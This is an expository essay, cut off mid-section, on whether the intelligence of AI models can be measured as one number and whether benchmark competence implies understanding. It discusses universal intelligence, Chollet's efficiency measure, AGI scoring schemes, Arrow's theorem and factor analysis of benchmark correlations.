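# Whether the intelligence of neural networks is a single quantity, and whether competence shows understanding

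## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples, and the best known are the systems behind today's chatbots. People who discuss these systems often treat two separate claims as one. The first is that each system has some amount of intelligence, so a single number could rank it against any other system or a person. The second is that a system that performs well enough has beliefs, or understands what it is doing. Psychologists and computer scientists have mostly argued about the first claim, while philosophers have mostly argued about the second.

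GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, raises both questions. OpenAI reported in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave the same model short questions about pictures. It passed 27.5% of the counting questions, even though one right answer in three tries was enough to pass. One picture contained 106 rings of the colour it was asked to count, and the model answered 56, then 78, then 121.

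Su and colleagues kept a question only if three people had answered it correctly, then discarded those that models already handled well. So 27.5% is a success rate on counting problems that are hard for models, and the perfect human record results from the selection. Other models count well in simpler pictures. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports that two of Google's Gemini models counted about 150 dots exactly in 80% of cases, while GPT-5 mini kept that accuracy only up to 7 dots.

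But selection cannot be the full explanation. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate 85 picture puzzles, such as following one rope through a tangle, so nobody chose the individual puzzles based on which ones a model had failed. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%.

Newer models also have gaps. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Eight days later, Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a test in which language models control a simulated robot. GPT-6.2 Astra came first and earned full marks for playing a toy piano, but Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Any particular gap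 may close. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* lists reading a clock face among the tasks that were hard for leading models "until recently".

Is GPT-6 Astra more intelligent than a person who can count the rings but cannot follow the first line of the mathematics? Does it understand the mathematics? Answering either question does not obviously settle the other.

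### How these systems come to have abilities

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. Training changes the weights a little at a time to bring the network's output closer to the desired one. Developers train a large language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. They then train it further to answer questions, for instance by rewarding good answers. GPT-6 Astra handles images as well as text.

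Nobody programs a model's abilities by hand, so researchers have to find out what it can do after training. They mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which they score many models. A model's capability profile is its levels of performance on different kinds of task. The 98% and the 27.5% are two entries in one profile, and the ranking claim requires a principled way to turn the whole profile into one number.

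### What a single scale requires

A scalar is a quantity given by one number, such as weight. Intelligence is a scalar only if it meets two conditions. First, any two systems must be comparable, meaning that A is at least as intelligent as B, or B is at least as intelligent as A. Second, the comparisons must be consistent, so that if A is at least as intelligent as B, and B is at least as intelligent as C, then A is at least as intelligent as C. For a finite collection of systems, these conditions are also sufficient. We can give each system a number equal to how many systems in the collection, including itself, it matches or exceeds in intelligence. Ranking the systems by these numbers gives the same order as the comparisons.

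Profiles alone do not always let us rank two systems. A system that is better at every task is plainly ahead, but often neither system is. In the results of Su and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra beats Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max on shapes and charts, 82.5% to 73.1%, and loses to it on reading text, 58.0% to 62.7%. (The comparison is rough because the two models' images were resized under different settings.) A weighted average will produce a winner, but which one depends on the weights. Astra's lead on shapes and charts is 9.4 points and Qwen's lead on reading text is 4.7, so Qwen wins if reading text counts for more than two thirds of the total.

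Access to tools can also reverse the ranking of two systems. GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Fable 5 on the puzzles of Zhang and colleagues when both models could only look at the images. When the models could write and run their own image-processing code, Fable 5 solved 50.6% and GPT-5.5 solved 37.6%.

Finding *a* number is therefore easy, because any fixed rule for combining scores produces one, and the resulting order is automatically complete and consistent. Several such rules are in use, and they disagree. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly digest of the rankings on the website Arena, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first overall in late November and Claude Fable 5.2 eighth, while Fable 5.2 led Arena's separate board for front-end coding and Carbon came fourth. Arena ranks models by users' blind votes, so it measures preference. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as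 OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 had moved ahead of Carbon that same month on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark scores. The ranking claim is interesting only if it means that some number is *not* arbitrary, in the sense that reasonable changes to the tasks and weights would leave the order roughly the same.

The meaning of the numbers also depends on their scale. On an ordinal scale, only the order counts, so the numbers can be replaced with any others that keep the order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because second place may be a fraction of a second or a minute behind first. On an interval scale, the distances between numbers count as well, so only the unit and the zero point can be changed. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps remain equal when converted to Fahrenheit.

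A proposal of November 2026 shows how much hangs on the difference. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests that one number could serve as "a shared benchmark for general intelligence". The number is log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$ it is

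$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. Lower is better. Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91 on OpenAI's main evaluation data, and a recent model that produced new mathematical results at about 0.76.

Loss has a good unit as a measure of prediction but, by Pachocki's own account, not as a measure of intelligence. He expects that as models approach the lowest possible loss, smaller reductions will bring larger leaps in intelligence. A drop of 0.08 took OpenAI from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and if he is right, another drop of 0.08 from 0.76 would increase intelligence more. Loss can therefore at most rank models by intelligence, without measuring how far apart they are.

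It is doubtful that perplexity even ranks finished systems correctly. Pachocki grants that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without changing its perplexity. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph, although almost three years of progress separate them, most of it from training after the prediction stage. For now, different laboratories' scores are also not directly comparable, according to Microsoft's AI chief, whom PYMNTS cites in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

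### The line from narrow AI to superintelligence

Much writing about the future of AI assumes that intelligence lies on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this the linear model and collect its classic statements. In 2005, Ray Kurzweil wrote of "narrow AI", which performs one specific function at or above human level, and expected it to "become less narrow" until it was as flexible as people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom placed the machines of the time far below a human baseline of general ability, and described a later system reaching that baseline, then matching the combined ability of humanity, then far exceeding it. I. J. Good had described the top of this scale in 1965 as an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing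 machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

A chess program that beats every human player sits below humans on this line because it can do nothing else. Position on the line therefore depends on breadth as well as skill, and someone has to decide how much of one makes up for less of the other.

The familiar graph of an intelligence explosion plots intelligence against time. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless intelligences fall into a linear order. The graph also requires the distances between levels to be meaningful. Suppose the levels at five successive dates are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. If only their order is meaningful, the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 describe the same facts equally well, and they show steady growth rather than an explosion. A forecaster can avoid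 this problem by plotting something that already has a unit, such as the number of open problems solved per month. That forecast may matter just as much, but it would not be a forecast of intelligence as such.

Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. A machine that is better than every person at every activity ranks above us however the activities are weighted. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires superiority in "virtually all domains of interest", depends only slightly on the weights. The problem arises around "human-level", where systems are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so their ranking depends on the weights.

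Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it cannot be overcome. They take intelligence to be the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and there are very many possible goals and environments. Anyone who wants a single score must sort these into types, give each type a weight and choose a formula for combining the results. They argue that for every way of doing this, another will be about as plausible and give a very different score.

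How serious this is depends on how strongly scores on different tests are correlated. The variance of a set of scores is their average squared distance from the mean, which measures how widely they spread. The correlation between two tests measures how closely their scores move together across the systems that took both. It runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of one test's variance that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.9 accounts for 81% of the variance, and one of 0.3 for only 9%. If correlations between tests are high, a system that is ahead on one is usually ahead on the rest, and changing the weights seldom changes the order. Statisticians then look for a general factor, one variable that accounts for most of what the scores have in common. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent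 that the correlations are weak. They expect weak correlations, citing the uneven skills of animals and the psychologist Howard Gardner's work on human abilities. They offer no measurements across AI models, so that part of their case remains open.

### Belief, intentionality and understanding

The claim about understanding belongs to the philosophy of mind. Understanding is a grasp of what something means or how it works. A belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way, can be true or false, and helps to guide what its owner does. Beliefs have intentionality, which is the property of being *about* something, as a belief that it will rain is about the weather. This technical sense of the word has nothing to do with doing things on purpose.

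People disagree about whether understanding is more than behavioural competence, the ability to behave correctly over a range of situations. A question from a visual test illustrates both views. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photograph of a library shelf and the question of whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra answered three times that there was too little space. The natural conclusion is that the model did not understand the scene. If it had answered "yes", many people would still hesitate to conclude that it understood, and would want to know how it reached its answer. Others would reply that we never ask people how they reached an answer before concluding that they understand.

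Behaviourism is the theory that to have a belief is to be disposed to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances. Functionalism is the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role between inputs, other internal states and behaviour, regardless of its material. So a functionalist, unlike a behaviourist, can say that two systems with identical behaviour have different mental states if their inner organisation differs. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance starts from behaviour. It is the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. John Searle opposed what he called strong AI, the thesis that running the right program is enough for having a mind. He accepted weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

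### Why the two claims are separate

The two claims are easy to confuse when a system makes a mistake that no person would make. Researchers can alter a photograph in ways that people don't notice but that cause an image-recognition network to mislabel it. Some critics have inferred that such networks don't really understand the things they label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel suspect that this inference relies on a linear assumption. If all minds could be ranked on one line, a single absurd error might show that the system ranked far below us. They interpret the errors instead as blind spots, comparable to human optical illusions. This is a reason not to rank the networks low, but it doesn't settle whether they understand what they label correctly. A critic could reject the linear assumption and still deny that they do.

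Neither claim logically implies the other. Imagine a family of chess programs that differ only in how many moves ahead they search, and suppose that each plays every position better than those that search less far. Search depth then ranks the programs by chess ability. One could accept this ranking and still consistently deny that any of the programs understands chess. Likewise, if every ability of every language model rose and fell together, a single quantity would measure their ability, but one could still ask whether any of them understood language.

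One machine might understand organic chemistry but be hopeless at contract law, while another is the reverse. Both understand something, but there may be no fact about which is more intelligent, just as there need not be one about a human chemist and a human lawyer.

Inferring understanding from a score requires a further premise, for example that any system above a certain score understands. Behaviourism comes close to supplying one, since it makes the right dispositions to behave sufficient for understanding. But those dispositions show up in a system's profile of scores across tasks, not in its total. Two systems with the same total can be good at different things, and a behaviourist would credit them with understanding different things. A high total might still be evidence of understanding, if whatever raises performance across many tasks also tends to produce understanding. Whether it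 does depends on how the systems work, so defining the terms can't settle it.

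## Formal definitions of intelligence that yield one number

### Universal intelligence

Anyone who defines intelligence as one number has to justify the rule for combining scores. In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) looked for a rule that doesn't depend on human culture or the human species. They started from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then defined each part of that idea mathematically.

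An agent here is anything that takes in signals and chooses actions. An environment is whatever the agent interacts with. It sends the agent observations and a reward, which is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent earns a dollar for guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps track of the results can do better. Almost any game, problem or exam can be described this way.

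The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

$V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment $\mu$. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could specify, including those that involve chance, in which the total reward never exceeds 1. $E$ is infinite, so its environments cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give each environment the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is its complexity.

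The complexity of something is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces a description of it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a few lines of code can print it, while a string of a trillion random digits has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Legg and Hutter want agents to do well on average if they expect simple patterns, so simple patterns must make up most of the test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of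 Occam's razor. A rule for choosing between hypotheses does not obviously tell us how much each environment should count when we compare two agents.

The formula ranks simple cases sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that records which actions led to reward scores higher, because it can exploit some regularity in almost any environment. The highest possible score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, given the same weights. Nobody could build AIXI or calculate any agent's exact score, because no program can compute $K$ in general. Legg and Hutter accept this because they offer the formula as a definition, not a test.

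### Dependence on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a reference machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run, and this choice can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent.

Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 4 bits and so weights of 1/4 and 1/16. Agent P expects rewards of 0.2 and 0.9 in them, and agent Q expects 0.6 and 0.1. Then

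$$\Upsilon(P) = \tfrac{0.2}{4} + \tfrac{0.9}{16} \approx 0.106, \qquad \Upsilon(Q) = \tfrac{0.6}{4} + \tfrac{0.1}{16} \approx 0.156,$$

and Q is ahead. Another reference machine may have a short command for something that takes a longer program on the original machine. If it swaps the two complexities, P scores 0.238 and Q only 0.063. Neither agent has changed. In fact Q leads only if the first environment is more than one bit simpler than the second.

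The choice of machine can greatly change the weights in the formula for intelligence, although computer scientists usually regard that choice as harmless. One machine can run another's programs using a translating program of fixed length, say $c$ bits, so switching machines adds at most $c$ bits to any complexity. This hardly matters for a string whose complexity is millions of bits. But the formula for intelligence uses complexity as an exponent, so a change of $c$ bits multiplies a weight by up to $2^c$. With a translating program of 100 bits, that factor can be about $10^{30}$.

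Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can almost entirely determine an agent's score. Consider an environment in which one particular first action brings zero reward forever and any other first action brings the maximum. Some reference machines give this environment 99.9% of the weight and divide the rest among all the others. Such a machine is a legitimate choice because every environment still has some weight. An agent that starts with the fatal action then scores at most 0.001, however well it does elsewhere, and an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. By making the fatal action the first move of an AIXI built for a different machine, Leike and Hutter can push its score as close to zero as they like. With a related construction, they can bring any agent that a computer could run as close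 as they like to the top score, even one that does nothing. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

Legg and Hutter conceded in their 2007 paper that the order of agents can change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. The later proofs do not refute this, because they rely on contrived machines that Leike and Hutter call unnatural. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One attempt compared machines by how easily they can simulate each other, but the procedure never settles on an answer. Requiring a short program to translate to and from a standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard. Contrived machines can also be close to ordinary ones. In one of the constructions, with the margin set at a thousandth, the contrived machine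 needs only 10 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, also objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex. This objection applies to natural reference machines too. Universal intelligence is therefore a family of scales, one for each reference machine. Each scale is exact and complete, but two of them can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

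### Efficiency at learning new skills

Universal intelligence scores an agent only on its results, however it produces them. Leike and Hutter observe that an agent could score almost as well as AIXI by memorising AIXI's responses for a large but finite number of steps. Such an agent would never learn anything, but it would still score well because later rewards count for very little in their version of the measure.

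François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, offers a definition that rules this out. He argues that skill is a product of intelligence and not the same thing, because developers can buy any level of skill at a given task with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. He identifies intelligence with the efficiency of acquiring skills. Each task contributes, in outline,

$$\text{value of the task} \times \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}},$$

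and a system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. (The full formula also averages over the different courses of training that a system might receive.)

Chollet, too, defines these quantities using program lengths. Prior knowledge is the share of the shortest adequate solution that the system already contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, as a share of that solution. Generalisation difficulty is the share that someone would still have to write, given the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. It is zero if that program also works in the test.

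Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.2 and the second needs 0.5. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of prior knowledge and experience gives 0.6/0.3 = 2 for the first learner and 0.6/0.6 = 1 for the second, so the first is twice as intelligent on this task. The agent that memorised AIXI's responses scores near zero because it contains its solutions from the start and has nothing left to generalise, whereas Legg and Hutter's definition places it near the top.

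Chollet's definition also changes what counts as the intelligent system. When a training algorithm produces a neural network that plays a game, he counts the algorithm as the intelligent system and the network as a "skill program", a fixed record of what the system learned. Under this definition, comparing two trained networks by their benchmark scores compares only their skills. To apply the definition to a chatbot, we would have to look at what it can still learn in use and allow for everything training has already put into it.

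The formula's result depends on several choices. If the two learners' ratios are reversed on another task, the values assigned to the two tasks determine which learner scores higher, and Chollet acknowledges that these values are subjective. The level of skill that counts as solving a task is also subjective. Someone must also choose the range of tasks and, because the formula uses program lengths, the reference machine. Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. For practical tests he recommends a human frame of reference, with tasks that require only the knowledge he thinks people are born with, about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion can be reduced to it.

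### Adding up human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use human abilities from the outset. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by working out which human test scores go together. The paper divides cognition into ten broad abilities, gives each a weight of 10% and adds up the results, so that 100% means AGI. It reports these scores for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025:

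| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

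GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in all ten abilities, so no choice of weights for these abilities can put GPT-4 ahead. But the claim that GPT-5 is slightly more than halfway to AGI depends on the weights. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each had a weight of 20%, and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40% equally, GPT-5 would score 74% and GPT-4 would score 41%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weightings could be reasonable. They also warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

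Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding at all, because a sum allows excellence in one ability to make up for the complete absence of another. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the scores for the separate abilities. At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, the lowest scores pull the result down more and more, and in the limit only the worst score counts. Averaged over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, GPT-5 falls from 58% (its total in an earlier version of the scores) to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

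Fourati has a point about bottlenecks, but parts of his rule are arbitrary too. At $p = 0$ the formula becomes the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of the scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. To avoid this he replaces zeros with a very small positive number, and GPT-5 then gets 16%. If that number were a million times smaller, GPT-5 would get about 4%. He also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to the roughly 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. But there is no reason to expect percentages on two tests of unrelated difficulty to agree.

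*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) fairly observes that an established theory fixes the list of abilities, so proponents of the approach cannot adjust it to suit a favourite system. It adds that the theory does not specify how to adapt the tests to machines or how to weight and combine the abilities.

### Tasks as voters

Perhaps we could avoid weights by comparing systems two at a time and letting the majority of tasks decide. Suppose that systems A, B and C take three tasks, with these results from best to worst:

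| Task | Order |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

Suppose system A beats system B on two of three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. These comparisons form a cycle, so giving each system a single score cannot represent them.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem that rules out a general solution to the problem of combining several rankings into one. It applies to benchmarks if we treat tasks as voters and systems as candidates. Suppose we want a rule that combines the tasks' rankings of three or more systems into one consistent overall ranking, for every possible pattern of results. If every task ranks A above B, the overall ranking should too. The overall order of A and B should also depend only on how the tasks rank those two, not on how a third system performs. Arrow proved that with finitely many tasks, the only rules that meet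 all these demands let a single task determine the outcome.

Under most practical rules for combining task rankings, a third system can affect how two others compare. For example, if three systems finish in the order A, B, C on three tasks and B, C, A on two others, B has the best average rank, 1.6 against 1.8 for A. Removing C, which came first on no task, changes A's average to 1.4 and leaves B's at 1.6, so A wins.

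Arrow's theorem does not apply to averaging the scores themselves, because averaging uses the sizes of the gaps as well as the order. The result then depends on whether a point on one task is worth as much as a point on another. In the circular example, if the best system on each task scores 90, the middle one 60 and the worst 30, all three average 60. Regrading task 1 as 100, 60 and 20 keeps the order on that task the same but changes the averages to 63, 60 and 57, so A wins overall.

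Real benchmarks have the same weakness. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt (2024) examined seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the order of the models differed between a benchmark's tasks, the more easily changes that should be irrelevant altered the overall ranking. This is a problem for measuring general intelligence, because a general benchmark needs varied tasks.

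Alexander got around Arrow's theorem by using infinitely many voters. Each environment counts as a vote for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, and a rule called an ultrafilter determines which sets of environments are large enough to decide the election. Exactly one of any set and its complement is decisive, and the overlap of two decisive sets is always decisive. This prevents circular rankings, because if A does at least as well as B in one decisive set, and B does at least as well as C in another, then A does at least as well as C throughout the overlap, which is also decisive.

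With finitely many environments, every ultrafilter makes one environment a dictator, which alone determines which of two agents is more intelligent, as Arrow's theorem would lead us to expect. With infinitely many, there are ultrafilters without a dictator, but mathematicians can only prove that they exist, not write one down explicitly. There are also many of these ultrafilters, and they can rank the same two agents differently. The definition therefore doesn't need weights, but someone still has to choose an ultrafilter.

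### The argument that every weighting is arbitrary

Each of these proposals leaves a choice open, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that this is because every weighting has a plausible rival. They support this claim with a dilemma. We can either favour the tasks and surroundings that matter to people or try to draw up an unbiased list.

A scale that favours human tasks measures resemblance to humans. Humans achieve their goals in only a small range of environments, and nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. We would think it unfair if dolphins judged our intelligence by how well we communicate by echolocation. Hendrycks and colleagues openly accept this consequence, since they set out to define human-level AI.

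Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect that trying for an unbiased list will either fail or produce many different composites that are equally justified. The proofs about reference machines, which they do not discuss, are strong evidence for this half of the dilemma. Legg and Hutter included every environment that a computer could specify, and still got a different scale for each reference machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also do not think that a cleverer formula would help. They consider one in which severe incompetence at an important kind of task lowers the total, much as in Fourati's proposal, and regard it as equally arbitrary.

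Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose replacing the single scale with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles ours, outwardly in how it behaves on tasks that require intelligence, or inwardly in the mechanisms it uses. Strange intelligence departs from this pattern and may combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, even within one field. A dog's intelligence is less strange to us than an octopus's, and they think AI is the strangest we have met so far. A strange system need not be less intelligent than a familiar one. They acknowledge that strangeness depends on the observer, since an octopus would classify the cases differently.

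### Purposes and correlations

One can accept this and still argue that a weighting needn't be arbitrary if it serves a purpose. A publisher looking for a translation system has good reason to give reading and writing a large weight and music none. Chollet's task values work this way, and he suggests giving high values to tasks that matter to people if we want to evaluate human-like intelligence.

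In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) go further and recommend measuring generality instead of intelligence. They first define it as a model's expected performance over a specified distribution of tasks. The distribution is another set of weights, and it has to come from what people want the model to do. Two models with the same average can also differ greatly, because one may fail only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. So they add a measure of how success is spread over levels of difficulty, in which a narrower spread counts as greater generality. This measure cannot replace the average, because it can favor the weaker model. If one model solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond, and another solves everything up to difficulty 4, the first is eight times as general by their formula. A user therefore needs both numbers, which form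 a small profile rather than a single score.

The appeal to purpose justifies using scores, but it gives only limited support to the claim that intelligence is a scalar. It can justify ranking one system above another *for translation*, but a different purpose may justify the opposite ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept all of this, since they hold that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest.

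Strong correlations between tests would give the scalar view better support. Suppose two tests have equally spread-out scores, and we combine them into two composites, one weighting the tests 80 to 20 and the other 20 to 80. If the tests correlate at 0.9, the composites correlate at 0.96, and it hardly matters which one we use. If the tests correlate at only 0.3, the composites correlate at 0.68, and many systems will rank differently on each. With strong enough correlations, Chilson and Schwitzgebel's rival scores would still exist but would differ little.

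Correlations cannot justify a single scale that covers every possible environment. Leike and Hutter prove that if one agent does better than another in some environment, it does worse in another. They construct the second environment by finding the first point at which the two agents act differently and, from then on, rewarding only the choice of the agent that did worse in the first. So no agent is ahead of another across the full range of environments in the way that GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4 on the ten human abilities, and every ranking depends on the weights given to the environments.

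The two replies therefore depend on each other. A purpose, even one as broad as doing the intellectual work that people do, excludes the traps and limits the range of tasks. Within that range, the abilities of the systems people actually build may be correlated strongly enough that the remaining choice of weights makes little difference. Testing whether this is true of those systems and tasks requires the scores of many models on many tests.

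## Statistical studies of how benchmark scores rise and fall together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every pair of tests in a battery correlates positively, the positive manifold. Spearman explained it with a single variable, general intelligence, or *g*. Later researchers found the same pattern in many batteries and populations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) states that one component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in human scores.

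The same calculations work for language models if we treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a test.

### Principal components

To put the tests on the same footing, we first rescale the scores on each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so $k$ tests have a total variance of $k$. Then we find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or we could increase the variance just by using bigger weights.) This weighted sum is the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those that do not correlate with the first, and so on, until there are as many components as tests. The variances of the components are the eigenvalues of the tests' correlation matrix. They add up to $k$, so the first eigenvalue divided by $k$ is the first component's share of the total variance.

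Suppose all $k$ tests correlate with each other at the same value $r$, and $r$ is positive. The best weights are then equal, $1/\sqrt{k}$ each. The plain sum of the scores has variance $k + k(k-1)r$, and dividing by $k$ gives the first eigenvalue,

$$\lambda_1 = 1 + (k-1)r.$$

Each of the other eigenvalues is $1 - r$.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed twelve benchmarks with a mean correlation of 0.79. If every pair had this correlation, the first eigenvalue would be 1 + 11 × 0.79 = 9.69, or 81% of the total variance of 12, which is close to the 9.53 (79.4%) that Zhu observed. For people, Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, give an average correlation between cognitive tests of about 0.45 to 0.50. On the same assumption, the first component of twelve such tests would account for 50 to 54% of the variance.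 By this measure, one dimension describes language models better than it describes people.

The percentage of variance explained by the first component is not quite comparable between batteries of different sizes. With four uncorrelated tests, the first component still explains 25% of the variance, because each of the four components explains an equal share.

Correlations as strong as Zhu's make the choice of benchmark weights much less important. Suppose one person ranks the models by their average score on six of the twelve benchmarks, and another uses the other six. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.79, the two averages correlate at 0.96. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the two people would disagree about the order of about one pair of models in eleven. If the benchmarks correlated at only 0.48, the averages would correlate at 0.85, and the two people would disagree about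 more than one pair in six.

### Factor analysis

A principal component captures as much variance as possible, wherever it comes from. Some of that variance may be peculiar to one test, for example because some models handle its answer format badly. Factor analysis separates what the tests share from what is peculiar to each. If there is only one factor, a model's rescaled score on test $j$ is

$$z_j = \ell_j f + e_j,$$

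where $f$ is the model's level on the factor, $\ell_j$ is the test's loading (how strongly the test depends on the factor) and $e_j$ is the part peculiar to that test. Two tests can then correlate only through the factor, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56.

A researcher calculates the loadings from the correlations. Here the square of the first loading is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the factor accounts for 81% of the variance on the first test, 64% on the second and 49% on the third.

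When researchers allow several factors, as most do, they can describe the same correlations equally well in many ways. One description might have a large general factor and two small ones, while another has three factors of similar size that correlate with each other. Researchers can't use the scores to choose between them. A factor also doesn't explain why tests correlate, since quite different mechanisms can produce the same correlations.

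The number of factors extracted also affects what a percentage means. Zhu reports that the first factor accounts for 74.5% of the common variance, the variance that the benchmarks share. A single factor would account for 100% of it by definition, so Zhu extracted three. Their squared loadings add up to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, and 7.79 is 74.5% of the total. The first factor accounts for 65% of *all* the variance on the twelve benchmarks.

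### Deciding how many factors to keep

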